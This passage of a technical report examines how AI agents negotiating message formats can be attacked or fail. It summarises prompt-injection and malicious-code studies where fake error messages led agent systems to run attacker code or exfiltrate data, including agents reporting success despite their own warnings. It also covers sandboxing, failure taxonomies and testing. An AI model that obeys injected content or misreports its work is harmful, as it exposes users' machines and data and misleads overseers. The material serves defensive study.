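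Signatures would show who wrote a protocol document and let Alice reject documents from unknown authors. Wibowo and Polyzos also discuss credentials from third parties. For example, a weather authority might vouch for a forecasting service. But a signature doesn't make a document harmless. AttestMCP doesn't protect against a server with valid credentials that sends malicious content, and most of the attacks that succeeded despite AttestMCP used instructions in content that the agent had legitimately retrieved. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP, and they assumed that users would read every approval request carefully.

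The most restrictive defence is a list of approved formats. Alice's owner reviews each document and any documents it refers to, and Alice rejects every other hash without downloading anything. The owner must also remove outdated documents from the list, or a counterpart could ask for an old version with a known fault. This defence keeps strangers' proposals away from Alice's model, but it gives up negotiation at runtime, and a human reviewer can miss a gap too.

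An agent's owner could require approved formats for payments and customer data and let the agent negotiate the rest. This works only if the model that negotiates the other formats, such as one for weather data, has no access to the payment tools.

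## What are the risks of running code that comes out of a negotiation?

Even if Alice reads a hostile proposal safely, using a model that has no tools, running the routine can still harm Alice. A routine is a program, and unless Alice restricts it, it can do whatever Alice's other software can do. It could read the booking files or connect to any machine on the internet, though it needs neither ability to read a weather forecast.

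### Who writes the code?

The counterpart can supply the code, for example by sending a finished Python function along with the protocol document. Alternatively, Alice's own model can write it from the document, as in Agora and ANP.

The second route is somewhat safer, because no code from the stranger runs directly and Alice's model may refuse to write something obviously harmful. But the counterpart still influences what the routine must do. Suppose a document allows the location to be a formula that the receiver must evaluate, such as the midpoint between two cities. The shortest way to do this in Python is `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as code. If Bob's model uses it, anyone who later sends Bob a "location" can run a program on Bob's machine. The harmful code arrives in that later message, which no model reads, so checking the document for malicious code would not find it.

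The two routes can also combine. A document might include a sample implementation that the model copies, or require a software package that the counterpart controls. Either way, Alice's machine runs the counterpart's code.

### The 2025 experiments with malicious code

The most detailed measurements of agents running harmful code come from systems whose agents did not negotiate formats. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In these systems, several agents work for one user. Some read files or browse the web, others write or run code, and in most set-ups an orchestrator decides which agent acts next.

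The user makes an innocent request, such as asking what a web page contains. The page displays a false error message, which leads the agents to believe they must run a piece of code to read the page. The agent that reads the page passes the message on as an ordinary technical problem, and the system tries to solve it. The system becomes a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program with legitimate permissions that an outsider tricks into misusing them.

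The code would have given an attacker remote control of the computer. The team changed the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt instead. They tried three error messages and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each combination, so most of these percentages rest on about 60 runs:

| Framework and set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
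| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's summary gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups. It seems to swap AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files, because AutoGen's rows in the table above average 67% to 77%.

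The attack's success rate varied as much with other kinds of input. With a malicious file on the user's computer, it ranged from 0% to 97%, and never exceeded 8% for MetaGPT. A screenshot of the web page, which has no machine-readable text, worked in up to 65% of AutoGen runs. The agents occasionally ran the code after transcribing a video in which the researchers read the attack aloud.

Testing whether Alice's model refuses harmful requests would not show whether her whole system is safe. When a user directly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o never carried it out, and it explicitly refused in 72% of cases. Yet systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web-page runs. Older prompt-injection texts, which contain open instructions to do something else, worked at most 1% of the time.

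In some runs, an agent recognised the danger and the system ran the code anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, but the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings inside the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run it. In another run, the orchestrator planned to read the file safely and practised on a dummy file, but then ran the real one. Triedman and colleagues describe these as individual cases and don't count how often they occurred.

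They also tested data theft with Crew AI, to represent systems that run inside a container, which separates software from the rest of the computer but doesn't protect the data inside it. The attack had the agents collect a user's personal details and send them out. It succeeded in 23% to 65% of runs with local files and 3% to 27% with web pages, depending on which models filled which roles.

### How far do these results apply to Alice?

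As with Han's experiment, Alice has more reason for caution than the agents in the study, which received the attacker's request from a colleague. But Alice may consist of several agents, with one reading the document, another writing the routine and a third running it. If the agent writing the routine notices something suspicious but only leaves a comment in the code, the agent running it may never take the comment into account. Alice's owner could prevent this by requiring that Alice not adopt the format after any refusal or warning until someone has resolved the issue.

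Error messages require the same caution. Agora's "failure" reply has a free-form body, so a counterpart can use it to suggest a "repair" that involves running a program. Alice can safely use the status to decide to stop, but she shouldn't let the text determine which program runs next.

All four models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. Newer models may be harder to fool, but greater ability could also help an attacker. Data theft generally succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o mini, and Triedman and colleagues suggest that stronger orchestrators complete multi-step attacks more reliably. The newer models Han tested behaved too differently from each other to settle the question.

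### What limits do Agora and ANP set?

In Agora, models handle everything from negotiation to finished code without human supervision, which Marro and colleagues present as an advantage. Their specification sets no limits on what a routine may do while it runs. Routines can also call other routines, so a harmful one written for a harmless-looking format could call code that Alice wrote for something else.

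The current Agora library may add its own limits, but its PyPI page doesn't describe any or explain how the library runs generated routines. In the page's example, the developer gives the receiving agent one tool, a function for looking up the weather. Limiting the tools restricts a model that can act only through them, but it wouldn't restrict an ordinary Python routine, which can open files and network connections directly.

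In ANP, agents generate code after they reach an agreement and before they run a joint test, so the test is the first time the code runs on the counterpart's messages. The counterpart also helps choose the test data. If the code can do damage, it can do so during the test.

Chang and colleagues propose a general security principle, "least trust", which gives each participant only the permissions that a task requires. A person must also use a separate cryptographic key to approve high-risk operations, such as transferring money or disclosing private information. This could stop a malicious routine from making a payment if the routine can't access the key. But the white paper doesn't include deploying new code among its examples of high-risk operations, and it doesn't describe a way to contain that code.

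In *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Emilov (2026) identifies the same omission in both designs and proposes a system, DelftClaw, that fills it. In DelftClaw, agents also send each protocol as a text document, which each agent's model turns into Python. The code may use only a small subset of the language and cannot access files, the network or other programs. The agent then runs worked examples from the document and adopts the code only if it passes all of them. Otherwise the agents go back to plain messages. Because the restrictions apply before the examples run, even code that fails them should do no harm.

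The restrictions left enough of the language for real message handling. Three Claude models wrote 360 programs for four protocols, ranging from an echo to a file transfer, and all 360 passed their examples. When the models worked from documents they had written themselves, 84% to 89% of programs passed. These documents are much closer to Agora's than the web pages in the 2025 experiments were, though they didn't come from a negotiation between two parties.

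Emilov showed that useful code can be written in the restricted language, but didn't test whether harmful code could break out of it. The worked examples offer little protection against a hostile author, who writes them along with the rest of the document and can leave out any case that would expose the harm.

### A protocol that the receiver can check

An older idea avoids new code altogether by sending a protocol as a Petri net. *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems* (De Silva, Winikoff and Liu, 2014) proposed this, drawing on de Silva's 2002 honours thesis. A Petri net is a diagram with two kinds of node, places and transitions, joined by arrows. Tokens on the places mark how far the process has got. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token, and firing moves tokens on to the places that follow.

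De Silva and colleagues add labels to the diagram. A label on a place describes a message the agent must receive before a token appears there. A label on a transition makes the agent send a message, run one of its own functions, read or change a variable, or test a condition.

In their example, an agent that wants to buy a laptop finds an auctioneer and asks how to bid. The auctioneer sends a bidding protocol as a Petri net. Before using it, the buyer's agent checks it in several stages:

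1. It checks the form of the diagram, including whether every function named in it exists, and looks for loops that would cause trouble.
2. It compares each step with an access list, which records who may read which variables and run which functions. A step that reads the owner's driving licence number might fail here.
3. It checks what must come before or after sensitive steps. Paying, for instance, requires an earlier step in which the agent wants the item, and a delivery step before or after the payment.
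4. It marks any step that fails as unsafe, then works through the diagram to find other steps that would lead to it. If the agent can't reach any ending without an unsafe step, it rejects the protocol.

A check like this can establish which of the agent's functions and data a protocol uses, whether the required steps are present, and whether the agent can avoid the unsafe steps, but not whether the auctioneer will deliver the laptop, which depends on a message that may never come. De Silva and colleagues have the buyer's agent request a guarantee just before paying. They call this only a partial solution, and a dishonest auctioneer could give the guarantee and then take the money without delivering the laptop. Their work was mostly theoretical, and they left building a complete system for later.

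Language models may make such formal protocols easier to adopt. *Ahoy*, by Joshi, Singh and Chopra, describes language-model agents that choose and carry out formally described protocols without protocol-specific programming. Such an agent doesn't need to generate a routine, but each message may then require a model call, which Alice and Bob wanted to avoid.

### Why can't Alice check ordinary code in the same way?

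Every possible step in the Petri net is visible as a labelled node, and the receiver already has every function the net names. A Python routine, however, can build a function's name while it runs or download more code, so its text may not show everything it will do.

There is also a mathematical limit on what a checker can determine about code. Suppose a routine performs a long calculation and then sends Alice's customer list to a stranger. To determine whether it ever sends the list, a checker has to determine whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, and the same limit applies to nearly every question about what a program will eventually do.

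Some code can still be checked. A checker can reject every program that it can't prove safe, which means rejecting some harmless ones. That is reasonable for a weather routine, which only has to pick out three values and perhaps convert a unit. If Alice's model writes something too complicated for the checker to prove safe, Alice can ask for a simpler version.

### How do the containment measures compare?

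Alice can limit the damage without proving anything about the code:

| Measure | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative format with a trusted parser | Any new code from running | The description can contain a wrong unit or ask for private data |
| Sandbox without network or file access | Reading Alice's files, contacting an attacker | The routine can return a false value, or escape through a flaw in the sandbox |
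| Limited tool permissions | Actions that the task doesn't need | The routine can misuse the tools it has |
| Static check before running | Commands or functions on a list | The list may be incomplete, or the code may disguise what it does |
| Human approval | Actions that a person recognises as harmful | The person may miss something or approve by habit |

A declarative format describes what a message contains and leaves the processing to a fixed program. Suppose a supplier sends rainfall in centimetres. Instead of having a model write Python for this, the agents could agree on an entry like the following:

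```
{
  "read": "rain_cm",
  "store_as": "precipitation",
  "multiply_by": 10
}
```

Alice's owner installs only once the program that interprets such entries. If this interpreter can only copy fields and multiply numbers, no document can make it open a file. A hostile counterpart could still propose a factor of 1, which would make heavy rain look light. This approach is probably the best option for formats as simple as the weather example. It is less suitable for formats that need complicated calculations, because each operation the owner adds to the interpreter gives a hostile counterpart another operation to misuse.

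Alice needs a sandbox for those formats, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Products called sandboxes vary widely. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes an isolated environment with files, a command line and controlled access to outside systems. E2B's *OpenAI Agents SDK* page advertises sandboxes with full network access. Agents that do long and varied work may need all this, but a routine needs far less. Alice's weather routine only turns one string into another, so it can run without files or network access. It should also have time and memory limits, because a document can describe a calculation that never ends.

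Bob's routine needs outside access to look up forecasts. Instead of the password to the whole database, Bob can give it one function that takes a date and a place and returns a forecast. The worst the routine can then do with the function is look up forecasts nobody asked for. This protects less when the function returns customer records.

Static checks are weaker on their own. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, running model-generated code on the user's own machine is a security risk. A 2024 version of AG2's local executor checked code against a list of dangerous commands to prevent self-destructive ones. Such a list can catch an accidental instruction to delete the user's files, but an attacker can look for a command that isn't on it, and a routine that quietly copies data may not need a dangerous command. As with message fields, a list of what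 is permitted, like DelftClaw's, is safer.

Human approval works best for actions whose effects a person can judge. An employee can check a £900 payment against an invoice, but might need several minutes to read a new routine and could still miss a harmful line. The weather negotiation and both routines cost about four cents, so paying someone to review each routine would cost more than it saves unless Alice used it very many times.

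The restricted language limits what a program can access but not what it returns, so even a perfectly contained routine can give a wrong answer. When Emilov had models design their own file-transfer protocols, all the programs were in this language, but those that different models wrote from the same document behaved alike in only 24% of pairs, compared with 79% for pairs from the same model.

Alice's other software therefore has to treat a routine's output as untrusted. A sandboxed routine could misreport the £900 in the earlier payment example as £90. The £500 limit would then protect the company only if code outside the sandbox applied it to the amount that actually leaves the account.

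## How do taxonomies of multi-agent failure classify these breakdowns?

When a routine reports £900 as £90, engineers have to decide what kind of failure it is, because a misread document, a coding error and an attack need different remedies. Failure taxonomies name the ways multi-agent systems go wrong so that people can count failures and compare systems. None of the taxonomies below was built from agents that negotiated their own message format, so applying them to such agents is an extrapolation from other systems.

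### MAST and its 14 failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known taxonomy, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Expert annotators studied 150 execution traces, which are logs of what each agent wrote and did during a task, and derived 14 failure modes in three groups from what they found.

Annotators independently labelled 15 traces to test whether people would apply the labels consistently. Their agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model whose kappa with the human labels was 0.77 then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Kappa was 0.79 on systems that had not been used to build the taxonomy. These values are good, though 15 traces provide little evidence about the rarer modes.

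In the latest version, system design issues make up 44.2% of the failures found, inter-agent misalignment 32.3% and task verification 23.5%. System design issues include disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. The task verification category covers failures such as stopping too early and checking results badly or not at all.

The word "misalignment" can mislead here. In AI safety it usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users don't want. In MAST it means that agents working on the same task fall out of step. Alice and Bob both want the forecasts delivered, and they could still have every one of the six failures in this category:

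| Mode | Meaning | How it might look between Alice and Bob | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses progress | Alice reopens a finished negotiation from the beginning | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | Alice guesses what "temperature for that day" means | 6.8% |
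| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the objective | The two start designing a format for climate statistics | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that would affect another's decision | Bob knows its figures are daily averages and doesn't mention it | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | Bob announces a change to centimetres and Alice keeps its old routine | 1.9% |
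| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | Alice's model concludes that a missing figure means "unknown", then writes code that uses 0 | 13.2% |

One of the worked examples is close to a format problem. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read the documentation, found that the username had to be a phone number, and tried the email address anyway. Cemri and colleagues classify the failure as information withholding, because the phone agent didn't pass on what it had learned.

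A line in a protocol document specifying the form of the username might have prevented that failure. But Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats can prevent the whole category of failures. They saw these failures among agents in the same framework that communicated in natural language, and they attribute many of them to agents being poor at inferring what other agents need to know. This seems to apply to negotiated formats too. A format can give Bob a field for stating that its temperatures are averages, but Bob's model still has to infer that Alice needs this information.

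### Four cases

The labels in the table below come from applying MAST's published definitions to failures that its annotators never saw. The middle column shows the labels for an annotator who sees only the messages. The last column shows the labels for one who also sees the routines and the logs of the machines that ran them.

| Case | Labels from the messages | Labels with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
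| Alice's routine turns a missing rain figure into 0, and nobody gets a warning | None | Disobeying the task specification |
| One agent reads a payment as £90, the other as £900 | None | None |
| A call written for a private repository creates a public one, because an older server handles it | None | None |
| A proposal contains an injected instruction, and Alice's model sends out customer data | Task derailment, disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification | The same |

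The rain warning fits one label, since the protocol document had a rule for missing figures and the routine broke it. But that label is right only if Alice's model overlooked the rule when it wrote the routine. If the model's reasoning mentioned the rule and the code didn't follow it, the failure is a reasoning-action mismatch, which belongs to a different category, even though the faulty line and the remedy are the same.

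The payment failure fits none of the categories. Both parsers follow the JSON standard, and neither agent withheld or ignored anything. An annotator might notice that the request contains two amounts but would not see which amount each agent used. The repository call fits none either, because the model read the description it had and used it correctly. The server's failure to give its version number could count as withholding only if the server counted as an agent.

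The injected proposal has the opposite problem, because a single sentence in it makes Alice's model drift from its task, break its instructions and step outside its role. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for multi-agent software, likewise links prompt injection through outside content to disobeying the task specification and to four of the six misalignment modes. These labels describe the symptoms of an attack but don't distinguish it from an honest agent's confusion.

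"No or incomplete verification" would also fit the first three rows, since a suitable check could have caught each failure. But it describes a missing safeguard and would fit almost any failure that reached a customer.

### Can a taxonomy of transcripts find faults in code?

Several failure modes apply only when a model is handling the messages. An annotator needs recorded reasoning to find a mismatch between reasoning and action, and a routine produces none. Failure to ask for clarification isn't a useful label for a routine either, because a routine can't ask.

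Some of MAST's traces come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, systems in which agents write software together, so its annotators do see programs and the discussion around them. If Alice's owner keeps the log of the session in which the routine was written, an annotator could find the fault there. But the method misses what the code does afterwards. A single mistake in a short writing session may affect thousands of forecasts over the following year, none of which produces a transcript, so a count of failures per trace would record it at most once.

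In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied over 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies, on tasks ranging from legal memos to auctions. Each agent ran in its own container with private documents and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. For every run, the researchers compared what the machines recorded, whether the final result was correct, and how each agent behaved in the conversation.

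In one of their security scenarios, an analyst agent worked out that the compromised machine was `vpn-gw-2` and objected when the lead agent isolated `vpn-gw-1` instead. The analyst's written explanation named the right machine, but in the record it filed, the field for the isolated machine said `vpn-gw-1`. The comparison matters here because anyone who read only the conversation would think the analyst had kept to its own conclusion.

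The resulting taxonomy has 20 failure modes, seven of which have no counterpart in MAST. One of the seven is an inconsistent cross-party record, where two parties' filings disagree although they have to match. The payment fits this well, since one agent logged £90 and the other £900. Another is acting on an approval or policy outside its period of validity. The repository call is at least similar, since it relied on a default that the older server didn't have.

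The study doesn't match Alice and Bob's case perfectly, because models handled the messages in its runs and it contains no routines of the kind Alice and Bob use. Software agents did much of the tagging, with people checking the most important tags, and the team makes claims about which failures occur but not how often. The team also ran both sides of every exchange and could read all the logs, whereas Alice's owner has only Alice's logs and can't detect an inconsistent record from those alone.

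### What failed debates have in common

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures in debates, where several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Its taxonomy is based on 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. A model extracted the failures from each debate, and software grouped them under six broad headings. People described the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they reported matched one of its detailed labels.

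The most common category was failure of recovery or correction, which appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. For example, agents saw a correction or a better answer but didn't adopt it, or they moved away from it in later rounds. Failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%.

The 94.9% largely reflects how the team selected debates. All had lasted more than one round and still ended wrongly, so nearly all had failed to recover almost by definition. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error. After adjusting for the mix of subjects, reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but recovery failures appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. A wrong framing of the question persisted through 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

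As in the negotiation game, a good outcome is poor evidence that the agents understood each other. Cemri and colleagues also found failures in runs that completed their task, and this finding should carry over to negotiated formats.

The recovery figures carry over less well because debates differ from message exchange in two ways. Debaters all answer the same question, so a disagreement shows up as two different answers. Here, Alice asks and Bob reports, so Alice has no forecast of its own to compare with Bob's. Debaters also get another round whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, while a routine gets one reply and Alice's model gets another chance only if something triggers the fallback. Pitre and colleagues caution that their collection doesn't fully capture agents that interact mainly through files, tools or outside state.

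The negotiation itself is more like a debate, and "premature consensus" would be a fair label for how quickly Alice accepted Bob's draft. In the debates, consensus errors increased in the second round, just after the agents first saw each other's answers.

### When every agent is right

Failure labels describe what an agent did wrong, but in the payment and repository cases it is hard to find an agent that did anything wrong. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a formal account of how this can happen.

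One of its two explanations is that an agent can't distinguish situations that need different actions. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions when the world is in state *x*, and let Ω(*x*) be what the agent observes in that state. An agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every possible observation *y*, all the states that look like *y* have some valid action in common:

⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *x* with Ω(*x*) = *y*

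If *k* states look alike and no two of them share a valid action, the best guarantee, even with random choice, is a 1/*k* probability of choosing a valid action. More reasoning doesn't improve this guarantee, and neither do extra agents that only talk among themselves.

In Alice's case, Bob's reply has no rain figure, and the day may turn out dry or very wet. Sending no warning is valid only on a dry day and sending one only on a wet day, but asking Bob is valid on both. Alice can therefore always act correctly, provided its routine can ask. The original `heavy_rain` function could return only true or false, so no default value would have made it safe.

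The same applies to the repository call. A call with `private: true` is valid on both servers, but a call that omits the field is valid only if the new server handles it. A rain figure of 1.2 without a unit is worse, because it could mean 1.2 millimetres (a drizzle) or 1.2 centimetres (a downpour), and Alice would have to query every forecast to be sure.

Heng tested the idea on 40 tasks in which teams changed, reverted and reapplied a shared setting. When the last event was hidden, three histories looked identical, and a frontier model solved between 12 and 17 of the tasks, not significantly better than chance, even with longer reasoning, voting or separate roles. When a sentence stating the missing event was added, the model solved all 40.

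The other explanation is that the agents have the information, but it doesn't fit together. Suppose three agents record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches, and two of them convert between millimetres and inches with a factor of 25 instead of 25.4. Converting there and back returns the original number, so their test passes. But a length of 1 m passed round all three becomes 1,000 mm, then 40 inches, then 1.016 m. A test between Alice and Bob alone can't find an error that only shows up when a third agent joins the loop. A simple chain, like the one from the traffic agent to the restaurant, has no loop, so checking that each neighbouring pair really agrees is enough.

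Rules that apply to the team as a whole can fail in a similar way. Heng describes a team of three agents that exceeded its joint limit of 20 commands in all five runs. With a running count shown to the agents, four of five runs still exceeded the limit. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, no run exceeded it. The £500 payment limit has the same weakness.

Heng presents this theorem about look-alike states as the first exact condition for failures that taxonomies classify as inter-agent misalignment. The condition is exact only once someone has listed the possible states of the world. Alice's model wrote a faulty routine because it didn't account for a reply without a rain figure, and the theorem doesn't supply that missing state. The proposed remedy is software that holds the shared state and approves every change. Like Kim and Kang's gateway, this is hard to arrange between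 two companies.

### The security list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web software, published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The seventh is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which introduces the list, gives the example of spoofed messages that misdirect groups of agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as messages without authentication or protection.

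A correctly identified counterpart can send the injected proposal over an encrypted connection without any spoofing, so the first entry in OWASP's list, "Agent Goal Hijack", fits better. It covers malicious content that changes what the agent is trying to do. If Alice then runs harmful code from the negotiation, the fifth entry, "Unexpected Code Execution", also applies. Unlike MAST, OWASP's list therefore separates the attack from honest confusion.

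It is less useful for the other three cases, in which nobody attacks anyone. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* reads the seventh entry more broadly, to include a lack of "semantic validation", meaning checks on what messages mean. On that reading, the entry might cover a hostile supplier who sends two amounts on purpose, but it would still not obviously cover the same message from a supplier with a careless routine, even though the company loses £810 either way.

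The tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", concerns misalignment of an AI's goals. Someone who searches incident reports for "misalignment" will therefore find both agents that conceal their actions and agents that disagree about a username.

### Is inter-agent misalignment one category?

There is a reasonable case for keeping it. It separates trouble between agents from a bad design and from poor checking, and those often call for different repairs. It also allows for uncertainty. Cemri and colleagues point out that the same visible symptom, such as a missing piece of information, can arise because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost part of the conversation. An annotator may be sure that something failed between two agents long before knowing which of them to correct. (The third of those causes, however, belongs to system design issues.)

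Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for 13.2 of the category's 32.3 percentage points, or about two fifths. In this failure, an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent.

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched MAST's traces for cases where one agent had misjudged what another knew, believed or intended. They excluded 258 traces labelled as inter-agent misalignment, because the supposed partner was a program that only ran code. Among 242 others, they found 39 clear cases. In one, a coding agent put a time in the form HH:MM into a field that accepts only an hour from 0 to 23, and the testing agent should have checked the format first. Two agents could easily make the same mistake with a negotiated format.

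The 39 don't show that the other labels were wrong. Ishfaq and Melo wanted data for training a model, so they also required each trace to have a clear question with a clear correct answer, and they rejected many that didn't. They based their reason for excluding the 258 on a detailed look at only eight. Still, a category that includes both one agent misjudging another and a clumsy exchange with a code runner is very broad.

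People also apply MAST's labels differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to classify three failures of forecasting agents under MAST and finds that one fits no single entry. It chooses information withholding as the closest match, but describes that mode as agents interpreting the same target differently. MAST defines withholding as not sharing something important, and two agents can share everything they know and still interpret it differently, as in the payment example.

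Inter-agent misalignment is a useful first category for failures in conversations between agents, but it is a poor guide to negotiated formats. The failures that matter most there either fit none of its modes or have causes that need unrelated repairs. A gap needs another sentence in the document, a repeated field needs a stricter parser, and a changed default needs an explicit value or a version label. Filing the missing rain warning under inter-agent misalignment would lead an engineer to search the negotiation transcript, even though Alice and Bob had agreed on the right rule there. Alice's owner would learn more from recording where the two sides first differed, whether in the document, the routine, the parser or the data.

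## How can agents test a negotiated format before relying on it?

Alice and Bob can test their weather format before any customer depends on it, but nobody independent can tell them the right answers. A conformance test checks that an implementation behaves as its document requires. For a fixed protocol, people other than the programmer usually supply these tests. For example, the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, has a Test Compatibility Kit that checks an agent against the protocol, according to the protocol's *Communication Model*.

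A negotiated format has no test kit or reference implementation, because nobody used the format before the two agents agreed on it. The models that write the tests have usually also written the protocol document and the routines, so the same misunderstanding can end up in all three. Emilov concludes that the protocol document has to include the tests, since no outside authority can vouch for code that a model writes when it is needed.

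No one seems to have compared test methods on formats that two agents negotiated. Emilov's DelftClaw experiments come closest, because models wrote some of the documents and all of the code. The other evidence in this section comes from internet protocols, 5G equipment and fixed agent protocols.

### Agreed examples

An agreed example pairs an input with the output that a correct routine must produce. Each of DelftClaw's four prepared documents contains four to eight of these examples. All the programs that models wrote from these documents passed the examples and also behaved like Emilov's hand-written versions on other inputs, including awkward ones.

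That is a good result for the documents and the models, but it is little evidence of how well the examples catch faulty programs, because there were none to catch. When models wrote the documents themselves, some programs failed to load or failed an example. For the three simpler protocols, different models' programs for the same document behaved alike in 76% to 92% of pairs.

Agora allows examples in a protocol document but doesn't require them, as Emilov points out. Alice can use the sample reply in the weather document to test its parser, but the example can't test Bob's lookup, because the right forecast depends on Bob's database.

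A set of examples should include messages that a routine must reject. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write tests for small data models, such as a university's course records. A rule is too strict if it rejects an example that should be valid, and too loose if it accepts one that should be invalid.

Even a pair of good examples can miss a common mistake. For the requirement that only students can enrol in courses, GPT-5 wrote a valid case with an enrolled student and an invalid one with an enrolled professor who was not a student. Many of Cunha and Macedo's students had instead written the rule that no professor can enrol. This rule passes both tests but wrongly excludes a professor who is also a student.

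A weather routine that checks only for the word "rainy" could pass one test with 12 mm of rain and "rainy" and another with 0 mm and "sunny". A third test, with 12 mm and "cloudy", would show that the routine ignores the rainfall amount.

### Round trips and comparisons

A round-trip test encodes a value as a message, decodes the message, and checks that the original value comes back. The test needs no list of correct answers, so a program can run it on thousands of values. It would catch a routine that turns 0.8 mm into 0, for example.

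But a round trip can pass although both sides are wrong. The weather document requires millimetres. A model that thinks it requires centimetres might write this pair of functions:

```python
def encode(rain_mm):
    return json.dumps({"precipitation": rain_mm / 10})

def decode(reply):
    return json.loads(reply)["precipitation"] * 10
```

Suppose Bob's function encodes 12 mm as 1.2, and Alice's function decodes 1.2 as 12. The test passes, and Alice sends the right warnings. But when another agent adopts the format document and follows it correctly, it reads Bob's 1.2 as 1.2 mm.

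A round-trip test can also pass when the error does immediate harm. If Bob's database stores rainfall in centimetres, Alice expects millimetres, and neither routine converts the value, then 12 mm of rain is stored as 1.2 and comes back from the round trip unchanged. The test passes, but Alice reads the value as 1.2 mm and sends no warning.

A differential test gives the same message to two parsers and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to know the correct result in advance, and the test can find disagreements in cases that no one thought to write down as examples. The parsers may still agree on a wrong result, and models' errors are often correlated.

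A differential test needs two parsers for the same kind of message, but only Bob reads requests and only Alice reads replies. To test replies this way, Bob would have to write a second routine that reads them, or Alice's model would have to read the same replies as her routine.

Emilov instead compared whole programs by connecting two as peers on the same network software. A script first ran an ordinary exchange, then sent messages at the limits of what each program should accept. Emilov compared the programs using the state that the document defines, because two programs can store records differently and still communicate correctly. Emilov chose this method partly because testing each program alone would miss problems that appear only when they interact.

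### How many random tests are enough?

Fuzzing means testing a program with many generated inputs, including malformed ones. Fuzzing a negotiated format is fairly easy because its schema can serve as a grammar for generating messages. For a rainfall report, a generator builds a valid message from a random date, place and amount of rain, then breaks one rule at a time by deleting a field or changing a type. Fuzzing a single parser mainly finds crashes and endless loops, but running the same inputs through two parsers also finds inputs that the two handle differently.

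Suppose two parsers disagree on a fraction *p* of the generator's messages. If the tests are independent, the probability that *n* of them all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, 100 tests miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 300 tests miss it with probability of about 5%. Rarer problems need far more tests:

| Share of messages on which the parsers disagree | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
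|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | about 3 million |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by *p*. Running three million parser tests is practical for a format this small because ordinary code can run them without a model call.

The harder problem is that *p* depends on the generator. Suppose a Python parser and a JavaScript parser read booking references that are randomly generated whole numbers. If the numbers have up to 16 digits, the parsers disagree on about 5% of them, because JavaScript rounds odd numbers above 2⁵³. If the numbers have at most 15 digits, they are all below 2⁵³, so *p* is zero and no number of tests will reveal the disagreement. Likewise, tests can't show how the parsers treat repeated field names if the generator never repeats one.

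Random tests can also easily miss errors at boundary values. If Alice's model defines heavy rain as "at least 10 mm" instead of "more than 10 mm", the routine is wrong only at exactly 10 mm, so testing that value will always find the error. With random amounts from 0 to 50 mm in steps of 0.1 mm, 300 tests have about a 55% chance of never trying it.

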